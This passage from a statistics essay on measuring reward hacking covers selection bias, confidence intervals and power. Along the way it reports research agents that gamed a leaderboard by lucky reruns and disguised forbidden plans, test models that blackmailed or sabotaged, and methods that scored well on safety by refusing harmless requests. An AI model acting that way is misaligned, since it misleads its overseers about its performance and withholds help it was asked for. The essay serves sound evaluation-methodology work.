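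Refusing more requests was also the easiest way to raise a single benchmark's score. On HarmBench, the methods that researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests had closed 80.1% of the gap, while the accepted methods had closed 28.6%. One rejected model answered only 6% of harmless requests. An exploit suite has the same weakness, because a model can avoid hacking the tasks by not attempting them.

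### Reruns and other lucky scores

After the runs, a monitoring program searched the agents' transcripts for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 cases. In 26 of these, the agent had rerun the same model, hoping for a luckier score. One agent reasoned that repetition was rational because this was "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In the other cases, agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data or disguised a forbidden plan, and a few did more than one of these things.

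Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. None of the more elaborate attempts ranked that high.

The gain here is luck, because the method did not change. Luck of this kind probably entered the search more often than the 26 cases show. No rule stops an agent from changing one minor setting and resubmitting, which gives it another draw from nearly the same distribution. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods used the same basic technique, so many of the 221 entries may have been close to reruns.

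When comparing the agents with 28 experienced human researchers, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the best score among roughly 150 methods is biased upwards. The humans contributed 30 ideas across seven of the failures, and the agents' best method won on all seven. But the humans had between one and seven ideas per failure and couldn't revise them after seeing a score, so the agents had far more chances to score well by luck.

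For a rough estimate of the bias, suppose there are four benchmarks with 200 examples each, the untrained model scores 50%, and every method truly scores 75%. The standard error on one benchmark is then 3.1 percentage points, or 6.1 points of gap closed. Averaging over the four benchmarks reduces it to about 3.1 points of gap closed. The best score among 150 such methods would exceed the true value by about 2.65 standard errors, or 8 points of gap closed.

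That would barely matter for deception, where the winner closed 82% of the gap, but it would be nearly a third of the 26% it closed for sycophancy. The true bias could be smaller, because the methods share test examples and differ in quality, or larger, because the estimate leaves out random variation between training runs.

The steady climb in scores is weak evidence of learning, because chance alone would produce a similar climb. Across the ten failures, the best score so far reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the run. If all the methods were useless and their scores varied randomly around zero, the best of the first 37 would on average reach 80% of the best of all 150. The results on the hidden benchmarks and the size of some gains are much better evidence that the agents found useful methods.

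The search itself also varied from one attempt to the next. The sycophancy score fell by 6.2 points when the researchers removed the forum where agents shared results. It rose by 6.1 points, from 23.3% to 29.4%, when they instead removed internet access but kept a literature review prepared in advance. Losing the internet is unlikely to have helped that much. Chen and colleagues report that repeating a single condition changed the result by more than the gaps between conditions, so neither figure is strong evidence about the effect of the forum or the internet.

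Luck can also decide which methods pass a cut-off. In a week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, agents tuned on a full set of ten safety problems at once, using Petri itself as the score. The researchers rejected any model whose rating for excessive refusals was clearly above the untrained model's. The winner scored 21.61 and barely passed this check, since the interval for its refusal rating, 1.024 to 1.071, began exactly at the limit of 1.024. Every model that scored higher, up to 48.02, failed it. The winner could easily have failed too if the researchers had measured it again.

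### Top-ranked and median methods under audit

For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down the leaderboard. They considered only methods that had improved every tuned benchmark and passed the capability check, and held 100 audit conversations with each model. Lower ratings are better:

| Rank on the tuned benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection |
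|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the median method gained 6.2 points and the winner only 0.4 more. On deception, the winner did slightly worse than the median method. The lowest-ranked deception method improved every tuned benchmark but made the model significantly worse on held-out benchmarks than no training at all. A small gain across the whole suite therefore did not guarantee a gain elsewhere.

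Chen and colleagues present this pattern as an open question and offer three explanations:

- The tuned benchmarks may have a ceiling. Once a method satisfies them, further gains need not correspond to anything that the audit measures.
- The models may have a floor. All of them are small and each method trains for only about 30 minutes, so the best methods may already be close to the safest behaviour that such a model can reach.
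- Returns may be diminishing but steady, with each further improvement in the audit requiring a proportionally larger gain on the benchmarks.

The second explanation is plausible for prompt injection, where the winner's rating of 2.1 is close to the minimum of 1. It is less plausible for deception, where the winner's rating is still 5.7, although a model this small may not be able to do much better. The data also don't rule out a modest advantage for the winners. The deception winner did 0.23 points worse than the median method, but the margin of error is about 0.9, so it could be up to 0.65 points better.

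Selection bias is a fourth possibility. The winner's lead over the median may be partly luck, which an independent audit wouldn't reproduce. Retraining both methods with new seeds and scoring them again on the tuned benchmarks would help separate the explanations. If the lead disappeared, it was luck. If it remained but the audit still found no difference, the ceiling or the floor would be more likely.

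In a side experiment, tuned scores also predicted the audit results poorly. The researchers let agents train only methods that a judge had rated as surprising. On sycophancy, this raised the best score from 23% to 34%, but the new winner did worse in the audit than the old one and only slightly better than the untrained model. On power seeking, both winners closed 41% of the gap, yet the surprising method was far safer in the audit. The researchers ran only one search of each kind, so we can't tell whether the higher sycophancy score reflects luck or fit to the benchmarks.

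### Training on scenarios that resemble the test

A researcher who sees a model fail a test may write training data that resembles the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic trying this on a problem other than reward hacking. The tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average.

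The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that resisted the temptation. This only lowered the rate to 15%. Training on responses that also reasoned about ethics lowered it to about 3%, and a dataset nearly three times as large lowered it to about 1%. But the training did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate set of automated audits.

The researchers then tried a dataset in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. It contained 3 million tokens (word fragments), compared with about 85 million in the large set of dilemmas, and looked much less like the test. It reduced misbehaviour on the test by the same amount, and the model trained on it did better on the broader audit. The researchers could not have told from the test scores alone which dataset had the wider effect.

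The improvement reflects fit to the test rather than luck, since it was large, it grew with better and more data, and a similar pattern appeared in a released model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training data, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

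The parallel with exploit suites is imperfect because training on imitations of a test shapes a model more directly than choosing methods by their scores does. Such training is closer to the repairs described in the previous section than to picking the best of 20 variants. Kutasov and colleagues also don't claim that their better dataset would prevent reward hacking in training that encourages it.

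### Why heavily reused image benchmarks held up

Older evidence from image recognition seems to contradict this. By 2019, researchers had spent almost a decade tuning image classifiers on the same two test sets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) repeated the original collection procedures to build new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 test set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet test set.

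They split each drop into three parts: overfitting to the old test set, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and chance. With 10,000 images, chance accounts for at most about 1 point. To separate the other two, they compared many models. If years of tuning had produced false gains, the later, more accurate models should have improved less on the new images than on the old ones.

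Instead, the more accurate models generally lost less accuracy on the new images. Each point of improvement on the old test sets came with about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images. The ranking of the models hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, the most accurate model lost 2.9 points, while a much weaker one, with 85.6% accuracy on the old images, lost 12.5.

The new images were apparently just harder than the original ones. When Recht and colleagues built another ImageNet test set from the images that human labellers had most consistently matched to their category, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original set. The comparison can't rule out overfitting that lowered every model's accuracy by the same amount, but it rules out overfitting that would mean the apparent progress wasn't real.

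A second study from 2019, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by Roelofs and colleagues, examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions. Contestants could check their scores on a public leaderboard repeatedly, but the organisers used a separate test set only once, for the final ranking. The researchers compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

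A suite of five exploit environments lacks several of the conditions that probably protected these test sets, most obviously size. The original CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, enough for a million models, all fixed in advance, to score within 3 points of their true accuracy, according to the formula from Bertran and colleagues. For five environments, the same formula gives a margin of more than 100 points.

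It is also hard to tailor an image classifier to particular test images. A fix that helps with one image in 10,000 raises accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point, which nobody would notice, whereas a fix for one environment in five raises the suite score by 20 points. Recht and colleagues suggest that the range of models researchers try may be narrow, and they note that many classifiers made the same errors on CIFAR-10. Anti-hacking methods, by contrast, can differ in the respects that a small suite tests, such as whether they penalise opening a certain file.

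The image test sets also had a well-defined source, so Recht and colleagues could go back to the same image collections and follow the same instructions. Even then, small differences in labelling moved accuracy by more than 10 points. Undiscovered exploits have no comparable source. If a method does worse on newly written environments, the team may have overfitted to the old ones, or the new ones may be harder.

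The team in the running example could repeat Recht and colleagues' comparison by scoring all 20 variants on five new environments. Because the variants are equally good, their new scores would have no systematic relation to the old ones. Even if some variants were better, the comparison would be hard to interpret with so few environments. Noise in the old scores would by itself flatten the slope of new scores against old ones, so a slope below 1 wouldn't prove that adaptive tuning was the cause.

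## What confidence intervals allow a generalization claim to say

Suppose a team scores one finished model once on its five environments, which the team has never used before, and the model hacks in none of them. These scores need no correction for selection or repeated use, but five clean results still support only a weak claim.

### What zero observed hacks permits

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For yes-or-no results, the Clopper–Pearson interval is guaranteed to capture it at least that often, even with only a few units. Its upper limit is the hack rate at which the observed number of hacks or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is the rate at which the observed number or more would occur only 2.5% of the time.

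With no hacks in n independent units, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, so

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n)

A team that only wants to show that hacking is rare can use a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% on the upper side and replaces 0.025 with 0.05.

| Clean units | Upper limit, two-sided 95% | Upper limit, one-sided 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71% | 63% |
| 5 | 52% | 45% |
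| 10 | 31% | 26% |
| 29 | 12% | 9.8% |
| 299 | 1.2% | 1.0% |

It therefore takes 29 clean units to show a rate below 10% with one-sided 95% confidence and, as Kaur calculated, 299 to show a rate below 1%. One hack among the 29 would raise the limit from 9.8% to about 15%.

A unit is whatever the claim is about. For a claim about new environments, the five clean environments count as five units, however many prompts each contains, and the model could still hack in up to 52% of environments of the same kind. For a claim about new training runs, each run is one unit. In the 2025 LeetCode experiments, screening with the true labels produced three clean runs. The interval for the share of runs that break out would have reached 71%, which includes the four in ten that broke out when the researchers trained more runs.

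Thaman reports Clopper–Pearson intervals for all the main comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 never hacked on the standard tasks, and the upper limit on each model's hack rate is 1.3%, which matches zero hacks in the 275 observations per model calculated earlier. If each task family counts as one observation, there are only four, and the upper limit on the share of families in which either model would hack is 60%. On the harder versions of the same tasks, Sonnet 4.5 hacked 1.8% of the time. This rate can exceed the 1.3% limit without contradicting it because the limit applies only to tasks like the standard ones.

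### Why the usual formula fails

The most common interval for a proportion is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n). It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results are roughly normally distributed. If a model hacks in none of five environments, the formula gives 0 ± 0, which implies certainty that the model never hacks. If it hacks in one of the five, the interval runs from −15% to 55%.

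Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and true rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Even with 100 questions, the nominal 95% CLT-based interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The same calculation for five questions gives 64%. Ordinary bootstrap intervals, which are built by resampling the observed results, also fell short, and they too have zero width when every result is the same.

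Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, an improved approximation, or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all rates as equally likely. They consider the Clopper–Pearson interval too wide. For five clean units, the upper limits are 43% (Wilson), 46% (Bayesian) and 52% (Clopper–Pearson).

For a claim that hacking is rare, guaranteed coverage is probably worth the wider interval. If the model's true hacking rate were 45% of environments, all five would still show no hacking 5% of the time, and the Wilson interval would then miss the true rate. It should miss on that side at most 2.5% of the time. Wilson intervals have about the right coverage on average over many possible rates, but a team with a perfect score is relying on their coverage in this particular situation.

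### Clustered standard errors

When results are rates or differences in rates, a team needs a standard error that accounts for similarity among responses from the same environment. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, with each environment treated here as a cluster. The formula starts with the ordinary variance and, for every pair of responses in the same cluster, adds the product of their deviations from the overall average. If an environment's responses all lie on the same side of that average, these products are positive and the standard error grows.

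Miller found that correcting for clustering about tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, from 0.44 points to 1.34. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction increased it by only 10%. Miller also advises reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions, which would make the size of an exploit suite clear. *evalci* (2026) provides clustered and paired comparisons in Python.

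But the method needs many clusters, which DROP has with its 588 passages. With five equally large environments, Miller's formula gives a standard error about 11% too small, because it omits a correction for having estimated the average from the same five values. Multiplying by 1.96 also makes the interval too narrow. Even if the differences between environments were normally distributed, this nominal 95% interval would contain the true average only about 85% of the time.

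*Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, describes the usual remedy, which is to include the missing correction and take the multiplier from a t-distribution whose degrees of freedom are one less than the number of clusters. It warns that the resulting intervals are often still much too narrow when there are few clusters. Very unequal cluster sizes worsen the problem.

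Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the problem by repeatedly drawing small tests from larger pools of real language-model results and checking how often a nominal 95% interval contained the score on the whole pool. The pools were GSM-Symbolic, which has school mathematics problems built from templates, and SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software repair tasks from 12 code repositories. The intervals came from a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole templates or repositories.

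| Test | Clusters | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | 50 templates | 97% |
| 100 mathematics problems | 20 templates | 93% |
| 100 mathematics problems | 10 templates | 85% |
| 40 software tasks | 8 repositories | 91% |
| 40 software tasks | 4 repositories | 82% |
| 40 software tasks | 2 repositories | 53% |
| 40 software tasks | 1 repository | 0% |

With one repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width. Ignoring the clusters would have given 83% coverage in that case.

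Qiu estimates the correlation within clusters, ρ, from other data and multiplies the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This raised coverage to between 93% and 98% on the tests with few clusters. For the five-environment suite with 1,000 responses, an average rate of 50% and ρ of 0.5, the ordinary margin of 3.1 points becomes 31 points. That is narrower than the 44-point margin calculated earlier from five environment averages, because the team no longer has to estimate the spread from five values.

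The gain depends on a trustworthy ρ, which nobody has estimated well for reward hacking yet. An anti-hacking method may also change ρ, for example by eliminating only some exploits. The correction failed when Qiu scored whether at least one of 16 attempts succeeded, and coverage with ten templates was then only 76%. A team that measures whether a model hacks at least once in several attempts might have the same problem.

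### A t-interval over five environments

The simplest interval for a comparison uses one number per environment. Suppose a team tests a model trained with its method and one trained without it, and the method's model hacks less by 45, 30, 60, 10 and 35 percentage points in the five environments (invented figures). The calculation is:

- The average reduction is 36 points, and the standard deviation is 18.5.
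- Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 8.3.
- With five values, the multiplier for 95% confidence is 2.78, so the margin is 23 points.

The interval runs from 13 to 59 points. If the team had treated its 1,000 responses per model as independent, the margin of error would have been at most 4.4 points.

The t-interval assumes roughly normal differences, an assumption that is violated when a method either stops an exploit or doesn't. If the method fails completely in one environment in ten, a suite of five will contain no such environment 59% of the time. Five similar successes will then produce a narrow interval that doesn't account for the failures. Five identical results would give an interval of zero width, as they would with the normal formula.

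Bowyer and colleagues also tried t-intervals on differences between yes-or-no scores. Coverage improved, but with few questions the intervals could be wider than the whole range from 0 to 1. For clustered data, they prefer a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own rate and estimates how much those rates vary. It was the only method in their clustered simulation with the right coverage at every sample size, but it had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same distributions that the model assumes. With only five environments, those assumptions would strongly influence the result.

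The interval from 13 to 59 points also applies only to these two trained models, not to new runs of either method.

### Resampling runs and environments

A claim about a method has to allow for new runs and new environments together. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studies a procedure for data in a grid, such as customers and films. For a grid of runs and environments, it works as follows:

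1. Draw as many runs as there are in the data, at random and with replacement.
2. Draw as many environments in the same way.
3. Average the hacking rates in the cells where the drawn runs and environments meet.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

To compare two methods, a team would draw runs separately for each method but use the same drawn environments for both. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the idea to more than two factors, which would suit a team that reuses the same prompt wordings in every environment.

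Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap can be exact for data in a grid of runs and environments. Owen shows that resampling both runs and environments errs on the safe side when there are many of each, by slightly overstating the variance. On a small grid, it can understate the variance instead. Resampling R runs shrinks the estimated variance between runs by a factor of 1 − 1/R, and the same applies to environments. The bootstrap usually overstates the variance specific to each run-environment pair, by up to a factor of three.

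With the invented variances from the section on training runs, the standard errors in percentage points would be:

| Runs | Environments | True standard error | Typical bootstrap estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 26.5 | 12.7 |
| 3 | 5 | 17.7 | 16.2 |
| 10 | 5 | 13.3 | 12.7 |
| 10 | 20 | 9.1 | 8.9 |

With a single run, every bootstrap draw returns that same run, so the bootstrap treats the variation between runs as zero. With three runs, the average estimate looks acceptable, but individual estimates vary widely, and three clean runs would again contribute no variance. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a formula for the same two-way problem that adds the variance clustered by run to the variance clustered by environment, then subtracts the part counted twice. On small data, the result can be negative.

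### Intervals after repeated looks

All of these intervals assume that the team would have reported the method whatever its score. If the team reports the best of 20 variants, the winner's interval no longer has its stated coverage.

In the running example, a perfect score gives an ordinary interval of 0% to 52% for the share of exploits left unfixed. This contains the true value of 50% only because an interval based on five environments is so wide. If each variant fixed 40% of exploits instead, a given variant would pass all five environments 1% of the time, but at least one of 20 would do so 19% of the time. In those cases, the winner's interval would miss the true value of 60%, so its coverage would be 81%. On a very large suite, coverage would fall to about 60% (0.975²⁰).

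The Bonferroni correction covers comparisons the team fixed in advance. It divides the permitted error rate by the number of comparisons, so with 20 variants each test uses 0.05/20 = 0.0025 and each interval has a confidence level of 99.75%. The correction works even if the results are correlated, because the chance that at least one of the 20 intervals is wrong can't exceed the sum of their individual chances.

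For adaptive looks, the correction has to cover every variant the team might have tested, and b bits of feedback can multiply the error rate by up to 2ᵇ. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* proves this limit without any assumption about the data's distribution. The team therefore halves its error rate for each bit revealed, so twenty pass-or-fail looks, which reveal 20 bits, require dividing it by about a million.

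These corrections change the two earlier results as follows:

| Use of the suite | Upper limit after 0 of 5 | Interval for the 36-point reduction |
|---|---|---|
| One look | 52% | 13 to 59 points |
| 20 comparisons fixed in advance | 74% | −20 to 92 points |
| 20 adaptive pass-or-fail looks | 97% | 36 ± 880 points |

No difference between two hacking rates can exceed 100 points, so the last interval excludes nothing.

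### Six, ten and 26 environments

A sign test shows how many environments these corrections require. It counts how many environments improved and ignores the size of each change. When all k environments improve, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)ᵏ, which is the probability that they would all change in the same direction if the method had no effect and each environment were equally likely to get better or worse.

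| Use of the suite | Permitted error rate | Environments needed, if all improve |
|---|---|---|
| One look | 0.05 | 6 |
| 20 comparisons fixed in advance | 0.0025 | 10 |
| 20 adaptive pass-or-fail looks | 0.00000005 | 26 |

No method, however good, can pass this test on the team's suite, even with a single look, because the smallest possible p-value with five environments is 0.0625.

The number of environments a team needs for adaptive looks depends on what it sees and when it stops. If it stops at the first pass, every earlier variant must have failed, so it could have tried only one sequence of variants. The ordinary correction for 20 comparisons then applies, and ten environments are enough. If the team continues after one pass and stops at the second, it needs 14. If it sees how many environments improved each time, it needs 142. If it sees which ones improved, even once, no number is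 enough under this correction, because each extra environment halves the p-value but also adds one bit of feedback. These are worst-case figures, and a team that made little use of the feedback would still have to meet them.

The test also requires the results from different environments to be independent. If one lucky training run lowers hacking everywhere, 26 improvements are closer to one independent observation than to 26. The test excludes environments where neither model hacks, because they show no difference in either direction.

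Thaman uses a sign test on models rather than environments. All 13 models hacked more on the harder tasks, which gives a p-value of about 0.0002. This supports a claim about other models on the same four task families. But the 13 models come from four companies, and if models from the same company count as one observation, the p-value rises to 1/8.

### Wording for three strengths of claim

The weakest useful claim concerns one model on a fixed list of environments. A team could write: "In 1,000 responses across these five environments, the model never used an exploit. The 95% upper limit on its average hacking rate in these environments is 0.4%." A Clopper–Pearson interval over responses is enough to support this claim if the prompts are independent samples of the ones the team cares about.

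A claim about the same model in new environments needs an interval over environments: "The model did not hack in any of the five environments. With 95% confidence, it would hack in no more than 52% of environments of this kind." If the team used these environments to choose the model from 20 candidates, the upper bound is 74%, and the claim should mention the other 19 candidates. A comparison of average rates should use a t-interval over environments instead of the Clopper–Pearson interval used here.

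The strongest claim, that a training method generalizes, needs an interval that accounts for variation across both runs and environments. With invented results, it might read: "In ten training runs per method and 20 environments not used in development, the method lowered the hacking rate by 36 points on average (95% interval 14 to 58, resampling runs and environments). We evaluated on this suite once." If the team evaluated on the suite more than once, it should instead state how many times, what it saw each time and whether the results influenced the method. The interval then needs a higher confidence level to account for the number of comparisons, which is 99.75% for 20 comparisons fixed in advance.

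## How many environments and runs a test needs

The strongest claim in the previous section rested on invented results from ten runs per method and 20 environments. Whether a real test of that size is big enough depends on the effect the team hopes to detect.

Power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a stated size if the effect is real. To find the smallest detectable effect, researchers fix the power, usually at 80%, and solve for the effect size. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends doing this before commissioning an evaluation, and cites an example in which Miller lowered the smallest detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5% just by sampling more responses per question. On a suite of five environments, extra responses barely help, so the team has to add runs or environments.

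When a design is too complicated for a formula, researchers can estimate its statistical power by simulation. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents persuade and coerce one another, simulated results using variances from a pilot run. With data pooled over three environments and 18 pairs of models, the study could detect effects of 2 to 3 percentage points. For some individual pairs in a single environment, no effect below 40 points reached 80% power.

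### The floor set by three or four runs

Suppose a team trains three models without an anti-hacking method and three with it. The first three all hack, and the other three don't. Even this perfect split gives a two-sided p-value of 0.10 under Fisher's exact test, because 2 of the 20 ways to choose which three of the six models hack are this extreme. With four models per group, a perfect split gives 0.03, and with five it gives 0.008.

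Fisher's test is conservative on small samples. With three runs per arm, a test that doesn't hold the total number of hacked runs fixed would give p = 0.03 for a perfect split, where every baseline run hacks and no treated run does. But a perfect split is rare unless the method is nearly perfect. If a method lowers the share of runs that hack from 80% to 40%, a perfect split occurs only 11% of the time (0.8³ × 0.6³).

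With Fisher's test, the chance of detecting that fall at the 5% level is:

| Runs per arm | Smallest possible p-value | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.03 | 5% |
| 5 | 0.008 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 25% |
| 20 | far below 0.00001 | 65% |
| 27 | far below 0.00001 | 80% |

To detect a drop in the hack rate from 80% to 40% with 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, the usual normal approximation gives 20 runs per arm, since (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.6)/0.4² is 19.6. MRC CBU's *Sample sizes required per group for 80 power with a two-tailed test* gives 24, and the exact test requires 27. Ten runs per arm is a lot for this field, but an experiment of that size would miss the drop three times out of four.

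A team needs fewer runs if it chooses a setting where every unprotected run hacks, as all ten did on the hard coding problems that Wong and colleagues used. The control arm then adds no noise, so detecting a 40-point fall, from 100% to 60%, takes 16 runs per arm instead of 27.

For a graded score such as the hacking rate, *What Broke & Why* gives a formula for the number of seeds per arm, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and Δ is the difference to detect:

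n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/Δ²

With a σ of 5 points, detecting a 5-point difference takes 16 seeds per arm, a 3-point difference 44 and a 2-point difference 99. Hacking rates vary far more. The variance between runs used in the earlier examples, 0.05, corresponds to a σ of 22 points. At that σ, 20 seeds per arm would detect only differences of about 20 points or more, and detecting a 5-point difference would take 314 per arm.

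According to the guide, researchers can also reduce σ. In one of its experiments, models with weights compressed to 4 bits varied about a third as much between seeds as uncompressed ones. This cut the number of seeds needed for the same claim from 56 to about 7.

### What five environments can detect

Now suppose the team has trained enough runs that noise between them no longer matters, and that the improvement varies between environments with a standard deviation of 30 points. That spread is realistic, since the gaps between GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4 on the four exploit types of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* have a standard deviation of 27 points.

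With five environments, the standard error of the average improvement is 30/√5, or 13.4 points. The average must exceed 2.78 standard errors to be significant. The true improvement has to be about 50 points for that to happen 80% of the time.

| Environments | Smallest detectable improvement (points) |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50 |
| 10 | 30 |
| 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 12 |

A 50-point improvement is possible only if the model hacks at least half the time to begin with. Going from five environments to ten narrows the margin of error by more than a factor of the square root of two, because the team also estimates the spread better and can use a smaller multiplier.

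### Dividing a budget between runs and environments

Small training runs are cheap. In *Steering RL Training*, a run took about three hours on four H200 processors, or 12 chip-hours. Runs that also recorded the model's activations took about 3.5 hours on five processors and cost around $60, or about $3.43 per chip-hour. At that price, a run without recording costs about $41, and the 54 runs needed to detect a fall from 80% to 40% cost about $2,200.

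No comparable figure exists for writing an exploit environment, so the following calculation assumes one. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so an environment that takes an eight-hour day to write would cost $1,200. With the variances used above and 20 responses from each model in each environment, a team comparing two methods could spend $10,000 in these ways:

| Environments | Runs per method | Standard error of the difference (points) |
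|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48 | 14.3 |
| 6 | 34 | 13.6 |
| 7 | 19 | 13.7 |
| 8 | 4 | 19.8 |

The best split is fairly forgiving, but spending nearly everything on environments and leaving four runs per method is a mistake. In general, the best ratio of environments to runs per method is roughly the square root of

(0.09 × cost of one run of each method) / (0.10 × cost of one environment)

where 0.09 is the variance of the improvement between environments and 0.10 is twice the variance between runs. Here the ratio is about one to four.

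Even the best of these designs can detect only improvements of about 45 points or more, because writing environments uses up most of the money. If an AI agent wrote each environment in a day, at the $4 an hour that Chen's team reports for its agents, and a person spent an hour checking it, an environment would cost about $180. Then $10,000 would buy 32 environments and 50 runs per method, enough to detect improvements as small as about 20 points. However, the agent would have to produce distinct exploits, not 32 versions of the same flaw.

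A researcher evaluating a frontier model can't retrain it and pays for every attempt. Thaman puts the cost of one episode, a complete attempt at a task, at $5 to $50. Twenty episodes in each of five environments therefore cost $500 to $5,000 per model. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, these 100 episodes have an effective sample size of 9.5. Running only four episodes per environment would give 8.0 for a fifth of the price, and the savings would be better spent on new environments.

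Similar arithmetic applies to seeds and test items. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the variance between training runs was roughly twice the variance from sampling test items. At that ratio, training a second run of each recipe reduces the total variance by about a third, as much as an infinitely long test would.

Some advice calls for fewer seeds. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn to act within safety limits, reports that the typical confidence interval narrowed from about 90% with two seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five, and that more seeds add little on most tasks. That advice is reasonable for scores that vary smoothly between runs, but when hacking either emerges in a run or doesn't, five runs per arm give 14% power in the example above.

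### Why significant results from small studies are too large

An underpowered study usually misses a real effect. When it finds one, it tends to overstate the size of the effect, because only an unusually large estimate can reach significance. *Beyond Power Calculations* proposed measuring this with an exaggeration ratio, the factor by which significant results overstate the true effect.

This is clearest when each run is scored only as hacked or not. If a method truly lowers the share of hacked runs by 40 points, a test with four runs per arm can reach significance only with a perfect split, which is a fall of 100 points. With ten runs per arm, the smallest significant fall is 50 points, so every significant result still overstates the effect.

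In Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure (2026), in *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses*, the same problem appears in simulated clinical trials. For a medium-sized true effect, they found:

| Power | Average significant estimate, relative to the truth | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.86 times | 5.5% |
| 20% | 2.12 times | 0.5% |
| 50% | 1.41 times | under 0.1% |
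| 80% | 1.13 times | none |

An earlier simulation in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* found that significant results averaged about 1.8 times the true effect at 22% power. This factor depends somewhat on the test and the sample size. With five environments and the standard deviation of 30 points, a true improvement of 20 points would reach significance about 21% of the time, and the significant results would average about 34 points, or 1.7 times the true improvement.

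Choosing the best of several variants makes this worse. Suppose that each of the team's 20 variants has a true improvement of 20 points, and that their errors are independent. Each variant has only a 21% chance of reaching significance, but there is a 99% chance that at least one does. The best of the 20 would show an improvement of about 45 points, more than double the true one. So a team that tries enough variants on a weak test will almost always have a significant result to publish. The corrections for repeated looks remove most of the false positives, but they also require larger estimates, so the results that still pass are exaggerated even more.

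### Two criteria that a weak test makes easier to pass

Low statistical power normally makes it harder for researchers to publish a finding, but it helps them when they claim that something did not happen.

In the 2025 LeetCode experiments, an intervention succeeded if hacking was not significantly higher than in models trained without the loophole and coding performance was not significantly lower. With three seeds per intervention, every intervention, including doing nothing, would have passed if runs had been compared with Fisher's test.

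The researchers avoided this by comparing problems instead of runs, but they also used a significance level of 0.01 rather than the usual 0.05. The lower level makes it harder to claim that a method has an effect but easier to claim that hacking did not increase, because an increase has to be about 22% larger to be detected with the same power.

Chen's team had a similar rule to stop its agents from making models safer by making them less capable. The team rejected a method if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of three capability tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval. The tests had 300 general-knowledge questions (MMLU), 200 mathematics problems (GSM8K) and 200 prompts with precise instructions to follow (IFEval). The team calculates that a drop of up to roughly 11 to 13 points could pass, and says the check can rule out a collapse in capability but can't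 show that capability is unchanged.

A drop right at that limit would still pass the check about half the time. A drop would have to be about 14 to 17 points for the check to catch it 80% of the time.

The winning method against reward hacking passed the check despite losing 10 points on GSM8K. All ten winners passed even though their IFEval scores fell, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. If training had no systematic effect on following instructions, all ten scores would fall about once in 1,000 tries. The ten checks reused the same 200 prompts, so they are not fully independent, but together they are good evidence of a loss that no single check detected.

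The overlap rule is part of the problem, because two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the estimates is significant. An ordinary test of the difference would have flagged drops of about 8 to 9 points, including all five of the large IFEval losses.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority tests

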